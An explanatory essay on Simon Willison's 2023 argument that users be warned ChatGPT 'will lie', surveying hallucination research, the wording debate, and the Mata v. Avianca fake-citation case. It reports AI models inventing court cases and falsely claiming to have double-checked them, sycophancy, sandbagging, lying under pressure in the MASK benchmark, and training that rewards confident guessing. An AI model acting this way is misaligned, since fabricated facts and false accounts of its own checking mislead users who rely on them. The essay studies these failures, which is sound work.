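# Simon Willison's argument that people must be told ChatGPT will lie to them

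## What the April 2023 post argued

In *We need to tell people ChatGPT will lie to them* (2023), a blog post of 7 April, the software developer Simon Willison argued that newcomers to the chatbot ChatGPT needed one blunt warning, and that a debate over whether a machine can lie was getting in the way. In *About me*, Willison dates the blog to 2002 and lists among his work the web framework Django, which he co-created, the data tool Datasette, and the term "prompt injection", which he coined for a security risk in systems built on language models. The post was the fourth in his series *Misconceptions about large language models*, begun a month earlier, and some of its reasoning is easier to follow after reading the earlier posts.

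### ChatGPT in April 2023

ChatGPT is built on a large language model (LLM), a program that learns from a vast body of text how to continue a text. *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (Bowman, 2023) describes the main stage of training, called pretraining. A neural network takes in text one word at a time and assigns probabilities to the words that might come next. Training then adjusts the network so that, in similar contexts, it gives a higher probability to the word that did come next. To turn such a model into ChatGPT, OpenAI also trained it on sample conversations written by people and on people's rankings of alternative answers by quality (OpenAI, 2022).

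A false sentence can fit its context as well as a true one. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) later put this in mathematical form in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They prove that a model's error rate when it generates text is at least about twice its error rate when it sorts plausible statements into valid ones and errors, less two correction terms that are often small. A model can sort correct from incorrect spellings well because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays follow no pattern. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the theory predicts false answers on at least a fifth of birthday questions, even when the training text contains no mistakes. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. They argue that further training often leaves the problem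 in place because most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", which makes guessing the better policy.

Such output is usually called a hallucination, which is a plausible statement that a model makes without any basis in fact or in its sources. A model that repeats a false claim from a web page makes a different kind of error.

For ordinary users in April 2023, ChatGPT also could not look anything up online and had limited knowledge of anything after 2021. OpenAI's help page, *What is ChatGPT?*, described both limits for the version built from its GPT-3.5 model. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) puts the end of nearly all the newer model's pretraining data at September 2021. OpenAI had announced a browsing feature on 23 March, in *ChatGPT plugins* (2023), but opened it only to people on a waitlist. Fortune (2023) reported in October that browsing had just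 reached paying customers.

OpenAI acknowledged the problem when it launched ChatGPT. Its launch post listed "plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers" first among the model's limitations and gave three reasons why a fix was hard. Training by human ranking had no source of truth. Training for caution made the model decline questions it could answer correctly. Human-written examples could mislead the model, because the right answer depends on what the model knows, not on what the people writing the examples know. GPT-4 later scored 19 percentage points higher than the latest GPT-3.5 on OpenAI's internal factuality tests, but its technical report says it can be "confidently wrong". Willison was therefore right that no attempt had fixed the bug, though developers had made progress in reducing it. A complete fix may be impossible. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites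 a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no LLM can be free of hallucination on all inputs.

### From a tweet to a slogan

The post grew out of a tweet on 5 April, in which Willison wrote "We accidentally invented computers that can lie to us" and added that nobody could figure out how to make them stop. He says he was mainly trying to be pithy and amusing, but the thought came from reading the survey by Sam Bowman, a researcher at New York University and the AI company Anthropic.

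The passage Willison quotes comes from Bowman's section on the lack of reliable techniques for steering LLMs. Bowman writes that more capable models are better at recognizing the circumstances they are trained in, so they are more likely to learn to behave as expected in those circumstances and differently in others. His two examples are sycophancy, a model's tendency to give answers that match the user's stated views, and sandbagging, which in 2023 meant a tendency to endorse common misconceptions when the user seems less educated. Sandbagging now usually means hiding capabilities, and *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?* (2024) reports a failed attempt to reproduce the older effect. Willison called sycophancy and sandbagging his two favourite new pieces of AI terminology. He also insisted that both were bugs and that nobody had meant the systems to behave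 this way.

Sycophancy and sandbagging are an odd fit for the rest of the post because they depend on who is asking, whereas a model can produce an invented citation for anybody. The tweet used the word "lie" for all of these, and after it Willison writes almost entirely about models making things up. "Bug" is also a loose word for that, if Kalai and colleagues are right that ordinary training produces it. Neither point matters much to the person Willison had in mind, who is deciding whether to believe an answer.

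Quite a few people replied that a machine cannot deliberately lie, and that the word "lie" anthropomorphizes LLMs by crediting them with human traits such as intent. Willison agreed that the models are "fancy matrix arithmetic, not entities with intent and opinions", but he kept the word for its "visceral clarity", which he considered worth the tradeoff. Strictly, a lie is a statement that the speaker believes is false and makes in order to deceive. Willison used the word more loosely to mean a convincing falsehood, and made no claim about what the program believes.

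Willison thought the clarity was worth the drawbacks because of what new users expect. He argued that decades of science fiction have taught people to expect an "AI" to be an all-knowing computer that cannot lie and can answer any question precisely. ChatGPT writes so well that it seems to fit this description at first, but the illusion weakens with use. LLMs fail "spectacularly," in his words, at logic puzzles, basic arithmetic, and requests for citations or links to sources. He was most concerned that they make things up. He referred readers to an Ars Technica article by Benj Edwards for an explanation of why this happens, and disclosed in a link note the same day that he had helped review the article.

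Willison then separates two problems. The first is that ChatGPT makes things up, which will mislead people who do not know this. The second is that people are tempted to treat ChatGPT as sentient, which it is not. Willison wanted to solve both but put the misleading answers first because he believed they were the most direct harm LLMs were doing at the time. He also thought that once people understood the flaws, it should be easier to convince them that ChatGPT is not a sentient machine out of science fiction. A person who hears that a computer lies might just as well conclude that it has a mind, and the post has no evidence for either outcome.

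Next he compares two messages and asks which is more effective. The first is "ChatGPT will lie to you", which is five words long. In the second, which is nearly seventy words long, the speaker rejects "lie" because lying implies intent, then rejects "hallucinates" as too human. The speaker then proposes "confabulates", a psychiatric term for filling a gap in memory with a falsehood that one believes, but rejects it too because the program has no human mind, and ends by hoping the reader has enjoyed the linguistic detour.

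Willison's joke is a good one, but it makes the choice too easy, because the long message is a parody of the argument in his replies and nobody would print it as a warning. "ChatGPT makes things up" is as short as his slogan and doesn't imply intent to deceive, and he uses nearly those words himself a few lines earlier. His case for "lie" over that sentence rests on the word being more forceful. He may be right that it is, but he did not test whether it changes what anyone does.

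### The web page that did not exist

Willison's favourite example of ChatGPT inventing things comes from a post of 10 March, *ChatGPT couldn't access the internet, even though it really looked like it could* (2023). People would paste in a web address and ask for a summary. ChatGPT could not open the page, but many addresses contain the article's headline, so it could produce a likely article from those few words. Willison gives the example of a Microsoft address that mentions Windows 11 and supported Intel processors. When asked for the processors on that page, ChatGPT would produce a list as if it had read the page.

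Asking ChatGPT to summarize a real page is a poor test of whether it can read the page, because a lucky guess can look the same as a genuine reading. Willison therefore invented four addresses on the Ars Technica news site, none of which led to a page, and asked ChatGPT to summarize each. One contained the words "Taylor Swift is secretly a panda", and ChatGPT declined, saying the article was entirely fictional. It declined another, in which Swift discovers a new breed of panda, in much the same way. The other two addresses both had Swift arguing for science education and differed only in the year. ChatGPT described the March 2023 article as a hypothetical one from the future and gave no summary. For the March 2021 address, it produced a confident paragraph about a tweet by Swift to mark a science teachers' conference, with background on her support for the 2017 March for Science.

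Changing the year in the address was enough to make ChatGPT produce a summary instead of a refusal, although neither page existed. Whether it refused depended on how plausible the address looked. The refusals also strengthened the illusion of web access, because they made it look as if ChatGPT had checked the page. Willison had used ChatGPT since its launch and says he nearly fell for it. He admits that after the panda refusals he briefly wondered whether OpenAI had added web access without his noticing.

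ChatGPT's statements about itself were also unreliable. Willison gave it a link to a Google document that anyone with the link could read. ChatGPT replied that it could not access the document and asked for the text or "a publicly accessible link", although the link was already public and ChatGPT could not have opened any link.

GPT-4 did a little better. For the Microsoft page, it explained that it had no live access to websites and that its data ended in September 2021. For the 2021 Swift address, it gave no such explanation and described an opinion piece that Swift had supposedly written for Ars Technica, where the earlier model's version had a tweet. Willison could find no pattern in when it refused and when it made something up. Given the same Swift address, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which could draw on a search engine's saved copies of pages, reported that the article was not available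 and offered search results about Swift instead.

Willison suggested a test for readers who still did not believe him. They could take a web address that ChatGPT seemed to have read, add some words to it, check that the new address led nowhere, and ask again. The test is outdated for ChatGPT, which can now browse the web. Willison corrected the post in August 2024, noting that other tools might still respond as if they had opened addresses they cannot reach.

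### Why he did not tell people to stay away

If people were falling for this every day, one could urge them not to use ChatGPT, or even campaign for a ban. Willison raises both ideas in the April post and takes up neither, because he was finding new uses for LLMs daily. He lists four from the preceding weeks:

- research on the design of an API, the interface through which one program talks to another, using GPT-4
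- reading a thermometer's temperatures over time from a video, which Willison's blog for April 2023 connects with an experiment in using a microwave as a pottery kiln
- a prototype for selecting rows interactively in Datasette
- converting the log of git, a program that tracks changes to code, into the data format JSON

Willison says he could have done all four without help, but that they would have taken so long he would not have bothered. He felt he had a "massively unfair competitive advantage" and that it would be unethical not to help other people gain it.

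The post gives two pieces of advice that conflict if taken literally. Willison wants to emphasize that tools like ChatGPT are powerful, harder to use well than they look, and worth both effort and caution. A few lines later he imagines taking the public by the shoulders and shouting "Don't trust anything it says!" Anyone who followed the second piece of advice would also distrust ChatGPT's code, and so would have no use for it in Willison's four projects.

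He answers that people can use a tool without trusting it if they choose the right jobs. He writes that ChatGPT is useful for all kinds of purposes, but "seeking truthful, factual answers is very much ...". He had made this argument more fully five days earlier in *Think of language models like ChatGPT as a "calculator for words"* (2023), where he recommends LLMs for work on language, such as summarizing an essay, pulling the facts out of an article or rewording a paragraph. He advises anyone who needs the model to work with particular facts to paste them into the request. The user can then check the answer against the source.

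Programmers can check generated code by running it. In *AI-enhanced development makes me more ambitious with my projects* (2023), Willison describes building a system to archive his ChatGPT conversations, and estimates that for everyday programming questions he got the right answer "80% of the time". He pasted one piece of generated code into his browser and watched it work. Another, a small web server, looked solid, but his testing showed that it failed whenever a request included a certain header. He fixed that himself with two lines of code.

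This largely reconciles the two pieces of advice. But pasting in the facts does not rule out hallucination. Willison had caught both Bing and Google's Bard adding invented details to text that should have come entirely from their search results. He also did not keep to his own distinction between factual questions and other uses. He used ChatGPT instead of looking up programming commands, which are facts, and he concedes in the "calculator" post that for many queries using an LLM like a search engine "works just fine". He was protected because bad code tends to fail when someone runs it, and because he had the experience to notice when a generated passage looked wrong.

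A newcomer who asks for a citation has neither protection, because a false reference looks complete and causes no error. The warning "ChatGPT will lie to you" gives that person a reason to doubt ChatGPT's answers but doesn't indicate which ones to doubt. The list of arithmetic, citations and links in the body of the post is more useful for that. On 30 May, Willison proposed that OpenAI put similar tips into ChatGPT.

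## Whether "lie" is the right word

Willison's defence of the word "lie" depends on three claims. The first is that misleading answers are the most direct harm that LLMs do. The second is that new users understand a familiar word faster than a technical one. The third is that, although the word may lead people to think of the program as a person, this harm is smaller than the benefit and can be corrected later.

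The claim about harm is the easiest to accept, because a person can be harmed just by believing a made-up answer. But Willison also writes that ChatGPT's command of language makes it seem like a genuine intelligence, which is presumably part of why people believe it. If so, the harm he wants to address first comes partly from the anthropomorphism he wants to leave for later.

### The replies on Mastodon

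Willison also posted his remark about lying computers on the social network Mastodon, adding that anyone who doubted a computer could lie deliberately should look at sycophancy and sandbagging. A user called Glyph replied that a computer cannot lie deliberately because it cannot form an intent. Glyph argued that people had trained the models in ways that predictably, though unintentionally, led to both behaviours. Willison accepts the point about intent in his blog post, so by then he was defending "lie" as a useful word and no longer as a literal description.

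Another user, Carl M. Johnson, thought "sycophancy" would work as jargon, but that "lie" was too common a word for anyone to remove its suggestion of intent. Johnson admitted that "lying" was punchier, but wanted the public to learn how strange LLMs are, including the limit on how much text they can process at once. That is a lot to ask of beginners, for whom Willison thought even "ChatGPT can hallucinate" was a much less useful message than a warning that it will lie.

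His answer on anthropomorphism was weaker. He told Johnson that he disliked it and wished ChatGPT did not use the word "I", but felt that this was "a lost battle at this point". The post proposes postponing that battle, which is not a good plan if it was already lost in April 2023. Willison offered a better message in the same reply, where he said he was happy to tell people that ChatGPT has a bug that makes it lie convincingly, while also stressing that it is only a mathematical emulation of language. This addresses both problems and is still short.

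One commenter proposed "bullshit" as more accurate than "lies" and just as punchy. Willison compares "lie" only with the long parody in his post, not with a short alternative like "bullshit".

Other bloggers agreed with Willison. Paul Bausch quotes Dan York, who concludes that technologists who want to help the public need to use plain language and "just say 'ChatGPT lies'". Bausch adds that his own search for the perfect word sometimes makes him less clear. But York's reason supports any plain sentence, including "ChatGPT makes things up". Another blogger argued that most users neither understand the statistics behind a chatbot nor want to, so it is simpler to call it a convincing liar. The same blogger advised trusting an LLM only with tasks you could do yourself, because then you can judge the result, which is good advice whether or not "lie" is the right word.

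### "Confabulation" and "bullshit"

Benj Edwards, whose Ars Technica article Willison recommended, preferred "confabulation" to "hallucination". He objected that "hallucination" makes the model sound human and may let a company blame the model for bad output instead of taking responsibility. "Confabulation" suits an invented citation because it describes filling a gap without intending to deceive, but few beginners know the word.

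Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, philosophers at the University of Glasgow, argued for the word "bullshit" in 2024. They took the term from Harry Frankfurt, who used it for speech produced without concern for its truth. In a passage quoted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, Frankfurt writes that a lie misrepresents the facts or the speaker's beliefs about them, whereas bullshit "need not be false". The bullshitter instead hides what he is up to. Hicks, Humphries and Slater separate "soft" bullshit, which is merely indifferent to truth, from "hard" bullshit, which also involves an intention to mislead people about the speaker's purpose. They are confident that ChatGPT produces the soft kind, and think it may also produce the hard kind, but only if one accepts some disputed views about what counts as an intention.

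They restated the argument for a general audience in Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*. When Macbeth hallucinates a dagger, his normally reliable eyesight has failed. ChatGPT, they argue, has no equivalent faculty to fail, because it produces humanlike text in the same way whether the result is true or false. They also worry that if people credit the program with agency, they may stop holding its programmers and users responsible.

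The philosophers made this objection to "hallucination", but it applies more strongly to "lie". A liar is at fault, while someone who hallucinates usually isn't, so "ChatGPT lied to me" blames the program. The choice of word need not decide who is legally liable, however. In June 2026 Willison linked to a commentary by Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders on a German ruling that held Google liable for errors in its AI search summaries. They argue that the law should treat an AI agent as the agent of whoever deploys it.

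"Bullshit" has its own critics. *Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?* objects that Frankfurt's concept does not apply to a system that isn't an agent. *The Polite Liar* (2025) answers this kind of objection by defining bullshit as the product of any process that rewards sounding convincing regardless of accuracy, even if there is no bullshitter. *Chatbot apologies* (2025) finds a gap in Frankfurt's definition, since a chatbot's apology can be hollow but cannot be inaccurate. Few schools or companies would print the word, but it has one advantage over "lie" for new users. It suggests that the same process produces true and false answers, so users can't identify a false answer by its manner.

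### Sycophancy and sandbagging

Willison's claim about deliberate lying relied on two behaviours that Perez and colleagues described in December 2022, using tests that language models wrote. In the sycophancy test, as *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) describes it, a user gives some personal background and core beliefs, then presents an argument and asks which of two stances the model supports. The score is the share of answers that match the user's view. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports that larger models repeated the user's preferred answer more often.

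This is flattery, but hard to call lying. The questions were matters of opinion, and the score doesn't show that the model held a different one. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) comes closer to testing for lies by using questions with right answers. The researchers first ask neutrally and keep only the questions the model gets right. Then a user asserts something false, for example that 18 − 12 = 5. A model that agrees has contradicted its own answer, which meets half of the strict definition of a lie. The other half is intent to deceive, and agreeing with a user's mistake is weak evidence of that.

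To test for sandbagging, Perez and colleagues placed a biography of a "very educated" or "very uneducated" user before questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. They reported that models gave more wrong answers to the uneducated user. A model that answers a question correctly for one user and incorrectly for another can evidently produce the right answer, so sandbagging comes closer to lying than anything else Willison mentioned.

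The finding is also less certain. *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?* describes a test of six models from 2024 with similar biographies and 750 reasoning questions. The biographies made no significant difference, and the models did very slightly better for the uneducated user. But the test left out TruthfulQA, so it did not check whether models repeat popular misconceptions, which was the original claim.

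Sycophancy has not gone away. *Pander Score* (2026) cites research that found pronounced sycophancy in many models, including a reluctance to disagree, and other work suggesting that it distorts users' view of themselves and the world. This supports Willison's claim that misleading users is a serious harm. But a person who expects lies will look for false facts and may not suspect agreement, so his slogan is limited as a warning.

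### Whether a model can contradict what it represents as true

In 2023 the argument about lying was mostly about definitions, but researchers have since found ways to test part of it. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) starts from the strict definition and separates accuracy from honesty, which earlier tests had mixed up. A model is accurate if its beliefs match the facts, and honest if its statements match its beliefs. An answer counts as a belief only if the model gives it consistently when nothing pushes it towards a falsehood.

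Each of the 1,500 test items gives the model a reason to say something false, for example by having it draft a press statement for an employer. The researchers then ask about the same fact three times in neutral terms, and add two related questions if the answer is yes or no. They count a lie only when the neutral answers agree with one another and the statement made under pressure contradicts them. If the neutral answers disagree, they record that the model has no belief.

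The published lie rates, which cover only some of the 30 models tested, ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2, with GPT-4o at 44.5%. Newer models have since replaced all of these, but the pattern across models may hold for longer than the individual scores. Models trained with more computing power were generally more accurate about facts (a rank correlation of 0.87) but tended to be less honest about them under pressure (−0.60).

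The test has two weaknesses as evidence about lying. Ren and colleagues built an intent to mislead into the scenarios but did not check whether the model had one. Many scenarios also involve a person who wants the falsehood. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists six types of scenario, including writing disinformation on request and continuing a draft that already contains false statements. Willison, by contrast, had in mind a newcomer who wanted a true answer.

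Kalai and colleagues got three different dates when they asked a model for the same birthday. Under the MASK rules, such inconsistent answers show that the model has no belief about the date, so none of them is a lie. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) similarly reserves "lying" for cases where a model knows the true answer and has an incentive to give a false one. By these standards, some LLM output comes close to lying, but the invented facts and citations that most worried Willison usually do not.

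This matters to a user because questioning can sometimes get a liar to confess. When Ren and colleagues took GPT-4o out of its role and asked whether it had lied, its answers agreed with the researchers' verdicts 83.6% of the time. But a model that has made up a court case has no true version to give, so a user who questions it, as one lawyer did when he asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, may get another invention. The word "lie" could encourage users to question it this way.

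Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, tried to measure indifference to truth directly. Their index is 1 − |r|, where r is the correlation between the probability a model assigns to a statement being true and whether it asserts the statement. The index is near 0 when r is near +1, which indicates sincerity, or near −1, which indicates systematic lying. It is near 1 when r is near 0, which means that the model's claims have little to do with its beliefs.

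"Machine Bullshit" tested small Llama models as shopping assistants, before and after training that rewarded immediate user satisfaction. When a product's listing did not mention the feature a customer wanted, one model claimed the product had it 20.9% of the time before the training and 84.5% after. When the listing showed that the feature was missing, false claims rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. The paper's Bullshit Index, which measures how little a model's claims depend on its internal beliefs, rose by 0.285. The paper concluded that the model had mainly become less committed to reporting the truth, rather than confused about it.

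That is good evidence that training can produce something like Frankfurt's bullshit, at least in small models. It also counts against the claim that LLMs are indifferent to truth by nature, because before the training, the same model's claims matched the listing in 62% to 88% of cases, depending on what the listing contained.

### Bug or design

Glyph also objected to the word "bug". Glyph argued that training aims at "believability", so false answers are a logical result of it rather than a malfunction. In December 2023, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy similarly wrote, in a passage Willison quoted on his blog, that hallucination "looks like a bug" but is only the model doing what it always does.

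Later work partly supports them. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) says that human raters often prefer confident answers to hedged ones, so training on their ratings can reward a model more for inventing a plausible answer than for admitting it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests of LLMs and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gives partial credit at most.

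"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes changing how tests are marked. Each question would include an instruction to answer only if the model's confidence is above some threshold *t*. A right answer would earn one point, a wrong answer would lose *t*/(1 − *t*) points, and declining to answer would score zero. If the model has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score for answering is *p* − (1 − *p*)*t*/(1 − *t*), which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points, so a model that is less than 90% likely to be right would do better on average by declining to answer.

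If the marking scheme is part of the cause, "by design" is too strong, because people can change the scheme. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, which have had no training after the first stage. A program that looked up answers to a fixed list of questions and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate, although it would make a poor chatbot. This is compatible with Xu and colleagues' proof that no LLM can avoid hallucination on all inputs because, as *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* explains, the proof counts any mismatch with the correct answer as a hallucination, whereas Kalai and colleagues allow a model to abstain.

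Glyph also predicted that later training would remove true answers wherever a falsehood was easier to produce and still satisfied the user. That has not happened in every case. Kalai and colleagues cite several training methods that reduce hallucinations and the repetition of common misconceptions. So Willison was right if a bug is behaviour nobody wanted, and Glyph and Karpathy were right that the program is working normally when it produces a falsehood.

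### Willison's later care over terms

Willison became more particular about words after 2023, mainly about "hallucination". In December 2024 Google's AI summary described a nonexistent sequel to the Disney film *Encanto*. *Google search hallucinates Encanto 2* (Willison, 2024) traced the details to a website where fans invent films. Readers objected that the model had done its job by summarizing the page. Willison agreed that this was "not a classic LLM hallucination", but still called it a "hallucination" bug in Google's wider system, which ought to have allowed for unreliable sources.

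The following March, in *Hallucinations in code are the least dangerous form of LLM mistakes*, Willison (2025) specified that by "hallucination" he meant cases where a model invents something, such as a software library. That September he endorsed a complaint by Mike Caulfield, who teaches people how to check online claims. Caulfield wrote that "hallucination" had once meant things made up out of nothing, and had become "nearly worthless" because people now used it for any error. In his example, a Google answer about a photograph accurately summarized false material online. By that standard the *Encanto* summary was not a hallucination, since a web page contained the claim.

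The narrower meaning is useful because the two errors call for different checks. Looking for the source will expose an invented citation. A repeated falsehood comes from a real page, so a user who follows the link will find apparent confirmation and must then judge whether the page is reliable.

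## People misled after the warnings were public

By the time Willison published his April 2023 post, a New York lawyer had already relied on court cases that ChatGPT had invented. OpenAI had acknowledged that ChatGPT could give false answers when it launched the program in 2022, but the lawyer later swore that he had not known this.

### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, alleging that a metal serving cart had hit his knee on a flight from El Salvador to New York in August 2019. Avianca asked a federal court to dismiss the suit because Mata had missed the two-year deadline in the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. His lawyers hoped to show that Avianca's bankruptcy in 2020 had paused the deadline.

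Steven Schwartz, who did the research, normally worked in state courts, and his firm's research service gave him limited access to federal cases. He had heard of ChatGPT from the press and his family and assumed it was "like a super search engine", according to *Mata v. Avianca*, the opinion in which Judge P. Kevin Castel later punished the lawyers. Schwartz first asked ChatGPT to argue that a bankruptcy pauses the time limit. It did so without citing any cases, so he asked for case law, then for specific holdings, then for more cases. Castel writes that the chatbot "complied by making them up".

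The firm filed the result on 1 March 2023. Schwartz was not licensed to practise in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the document under penalty of perjury. LoDuca had looked it over for style and grammar but had not read any of the cases.

One of the invented cases was *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, supposedly a 2019 federal appeals court ruling that a bankruptcy had paused the Montreal Convention's time limit, which was what Mata needed. The ruling carried the names of real judges and a correctly formatted citation, and it cited several other cases that did not exist. In the longer version the lawyers supplied later, a claim over the death of George Scaria Varghese turns into a complaint by Anish Varghese, who had lost his seat on an overbooked flight. Castel calls the legal analysis "gibberish".

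On 15 March Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of the cases, and listed seven. LoDuca passed their brief to Schwartz without reading it. Schwartz read it, but said he "just never thought it could be made up." He testified that he had assumed ChatGPT had found the cases somewhere and that they might be unpublished or hard to get.

Castel could not find several of the cases either, and on 11 and 12 April he ordered LoDuca to produce copies of nine decisions. LoDuca filed eight of them on 25 April, some only as excerpts, with an affidavit that Schwartz had written. The affidavit said the copies were what an unnamed "online database" had made available. Willison (2023) identified the database as ChatGPT in *Lawyer cites fake cases invented by ChatGPT, judge is not amused*, a reconstruction from the court file that he posted on 27 May. The first five attachments were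 scans of ChatGPT screenshots that still showed the down arrow from its interface.

On 4 May Castel wrote that six of the decisions appeared to be bogus and ordered LoDuca to explain why he should not face sanctions. Schwartz (2023) gave the explanation in *Affidavit*, filed on 25 May. He swore that he had never used ChatGPT for legal research before and was "unaware of the possibility that its content could be false".

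Schwartz attached screenshots of a chat in which he asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case. It said yes. When he asked for its source, it apologized for the confusion and claimed that "upon double-checking" it had found the case, which was available on the legal databases Westlaw and LexisNexis. It said the other cases were real too.

ChatGPT had no way to check, and Willison called its claim about the databases "a flat out lie". He explained the claim as the most likely continuation of the conversation, since people asked whether they are sure often reply that they have double-checked. He also blamed the chatbot's use of the word "I", which encourages people to question it about its own workings. The illusion of a mind, which Willison had wanted to tackle second, made the false answer more convincing in this case.

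ChatGPT's claim to have double-checked may not have convinced Schwartz. His May affidavit gave the impression that he had questioned ChatGPT about the cases before filing them. In a declaration of 6 June, he said he had asked only after the order of 4 May, when he already "highly suspected" that *Varghese* was fake. He wrote that the reply confirmed ChatGPT was answering "without regard for the truth", which is close to Frankfurt's definition of bullshit. Castel treated the conflicting explanations as evidence of bad faith.

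The judge saw nothing improper in lawyers using a reliable AI tool, and wrote that the record would look quite different if the two lawyers had owned up soon after Avianca's brief. On 22 June he fined them and their firm $5,000 jointly. He also ordered them to write to Mata and to each judge named as the author of a fake ruling.

### Whether a warning would have helped

Willison doubted that every step was an innocent mistake. He had seen ChatGPT's convincing citations fool people many times, so the filing of 1 March did not surprise him. He found the longer documents from April harder to explain. When he tried to get ChatGPT to expand the *Varghese* citation into a full case, it was surprisingly difficult to avoid obvious warnings in the output, even with the older GPT-3.5 model. He suggested that the lawyers might have submitted the documents deliberately to cover up their first mistake.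 But he was testing ChatGPT months after Schwartz had used it, and he later found a prompt that sometimes produced a realistic summary.

Castel's findings support part of this suspicion. He tied Schwartz's bad faith to the April affidavit, which did not disclose that Schwartz had looked for *Varghese* and failed to find it. He wrote that "poor and sloppy research" alone would only have been unreasonable. He concluded that Schwartz had been aware of a high probability that two of the cases did not exist and had avoided confirming it, but not that Schwartz had known from the start.

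If Schwartz's account of the first filing is true, he was the sort of person Willison had in mind. He expected ChatGPT to work like a search engine, and no one had told him that it could make up a case. This also explains why, when he searched for *Varghese* on a free website and found nothing, he looked for a reason other than fabrication. A blunt warning might have led him to suspect that ChatGPT had invented the case.

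The same warning would probably have done less in April. By then Avianca's lawyers had told Schwartz which cases they could not find, a far more precise warning than "ChatGPT will lie to you", and he still helped to file them again. Schwartz claimed that until May he could not imagine the cases were invented, which Castel called "highly dubious". Admitting the mistake had also become embarrassing, and a warning about ChatGPT would not have changed that. LoDuca, who signed the filings, trusted his colleague of more than 25 years and had not used ChatGPT himself, so he would not have seen a warning on its page.

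When Willison wrote about the case, the page had a footer stating that ChatGPT "may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts". People often told him that such mistakes were the user's fault, and he replied that users ignore warnings and footnotes, as anyone who designs products knows. He took the case as proof that even lawyers don't read them. The case doesn't quite prove this, because he was quoting the footer as it stood in May and Schwartz had done his research before March. But if users skip a footer, it makes little difference whether it uses the word "inaccurate" or "lie". Willison's next post proposed putting tips beside the answers instead.

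### The prediction and the count

Willison expected the story to work better than small print. He wrote that people "do respond well to stories", and he suspected that this one would spread widely, as it did, and "inoculate a lot of lawyers and other professionals" against similar mistakes. He also noticed that the problem might already be common. His post quotes a law professor who had just spoken to a partner at a big firm, and the partner had received memos with fake citations from at least two junior lawyers.

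Two years later, on 25 May 2025, Willison (2025) wrote that he had "naively assumed" this. He had been looking at a database of AI hallucination cases kept by Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in France. It listed 116 cases from 12 countries, 20 of them from that month. Willison (2025) noted that the total was 168 by 3 July, in a post about a trial judge who had issued an order based on invented cases. An appeals court stopped the order. Like LoDuca, the judge had relied on material someone else had taken from a chatbot.

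The count has since grown much larger. Charlotin's database page, *AI Hallucination Cases*, listed 1,455 cases in May 2026, and *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reported 2,334 on 23 November.

Charlotin counts decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, plus a few in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. Most involve people who represented themselves, although Willison described the database as a record of lawyers. Hicks (2026) reports in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that just over 800 of the more than 2,000 decisions involve licensed lawyers. Willison's prediction was about professionals, so the number of lawyer cases is the fairer test of it, and that number is still far higher than he hoped.

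Riana Pfefferkorn examined the American cases in October 2025 in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* The database then held 160 involving people without a lawyer and 114 involving lawyers. Of the 129 firms and public offices in the lawyers' cases, half were solo practices and another 40% were firms of 2 to 25 lawyers. Only 34 of the 114 cases named the AI tool, and 18 of those involved some version of ChatGPT.

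These shares don't show that lawyers in small firms are more careless. Pfefferkorn describes the profession as dominated by small and solo practices, so they would make up much of any sample. They may also have less help and less time to check. People without a lawyer are in a worse position. Many turn to a chatbot when they cannot afford legal advice, and they lack the training that might help them spot a fake ruling.

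Pfefferkorn found that in many of the cases, the lawyer had not understood that AI tools could give inaccurate results. The court orders in the sample run from June 2023, the month of the *Mata* sanctions, to October 2025, and Pfefferkorn notes that the database had gained dozens of cases since the American Bar Association issued a formal opinion warning about such tools in July 2024. Some judges had lost patience with this excuse. PC Gamer's *Judge sends hangdog lawyer to AI school after he's caught using ChatGPT* reports that the bankruptcy judge Michael Slade thought any lawyer still unaware of the danger was "living in a cloud". Some of these lawyers may have known more than they admitted, since ignorance is a convenient plea. But if even half were telling the truth, Willison was right that people still needed to be told, though he overestimated how many would learn of the danger from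 a famous story.

Pfefferkorn suggested requiring every lawyer to declare in every case that they understood the tools can make mistakes, and requiring training on the subject. Pfefferkorn still expected some lawyers to sign the declaration and then cite invented cases in their filings.

### Limits of the count

The database cannot show how often AI misleads people in court, because nobody knows how many filings people have prepared with its help. That number has clearly risen. The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution is slowly turning into an existential paperwork* describes a study that ran an AI-text detector on 1,600 federal complaints. The detector flagged 1% of those from 2023, 3.5% from 2024, 10.5% from 2025 and 18% from early 2026. The number of fake citations could therefore have risen even if each user had become more careful.

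More of the cases are also being found. Charlotin started the database only in April 2025 and finds cases through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction, so the early totals rose partly because he was finding older decisions. Lawyers and judges also have better ways to catch fake citations. In 2024 the Free Law Project, the American non-profit that published Hicks's article, launched a tool that lets developers check all the citations in a brief against more than 18 million records.

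The database also does not record people who heeded the warning. If a lawyer remembers *Mata*, looks up a citation and deletes it, the deletion will not appear in a court decision. The story may have taught thousands of lawyers to check their citations, even though it did not prevent the 800 cases. Willison's admission that he was naive is fair if he expected the problem to fade, but the number of cases does not show that the story had no effect.

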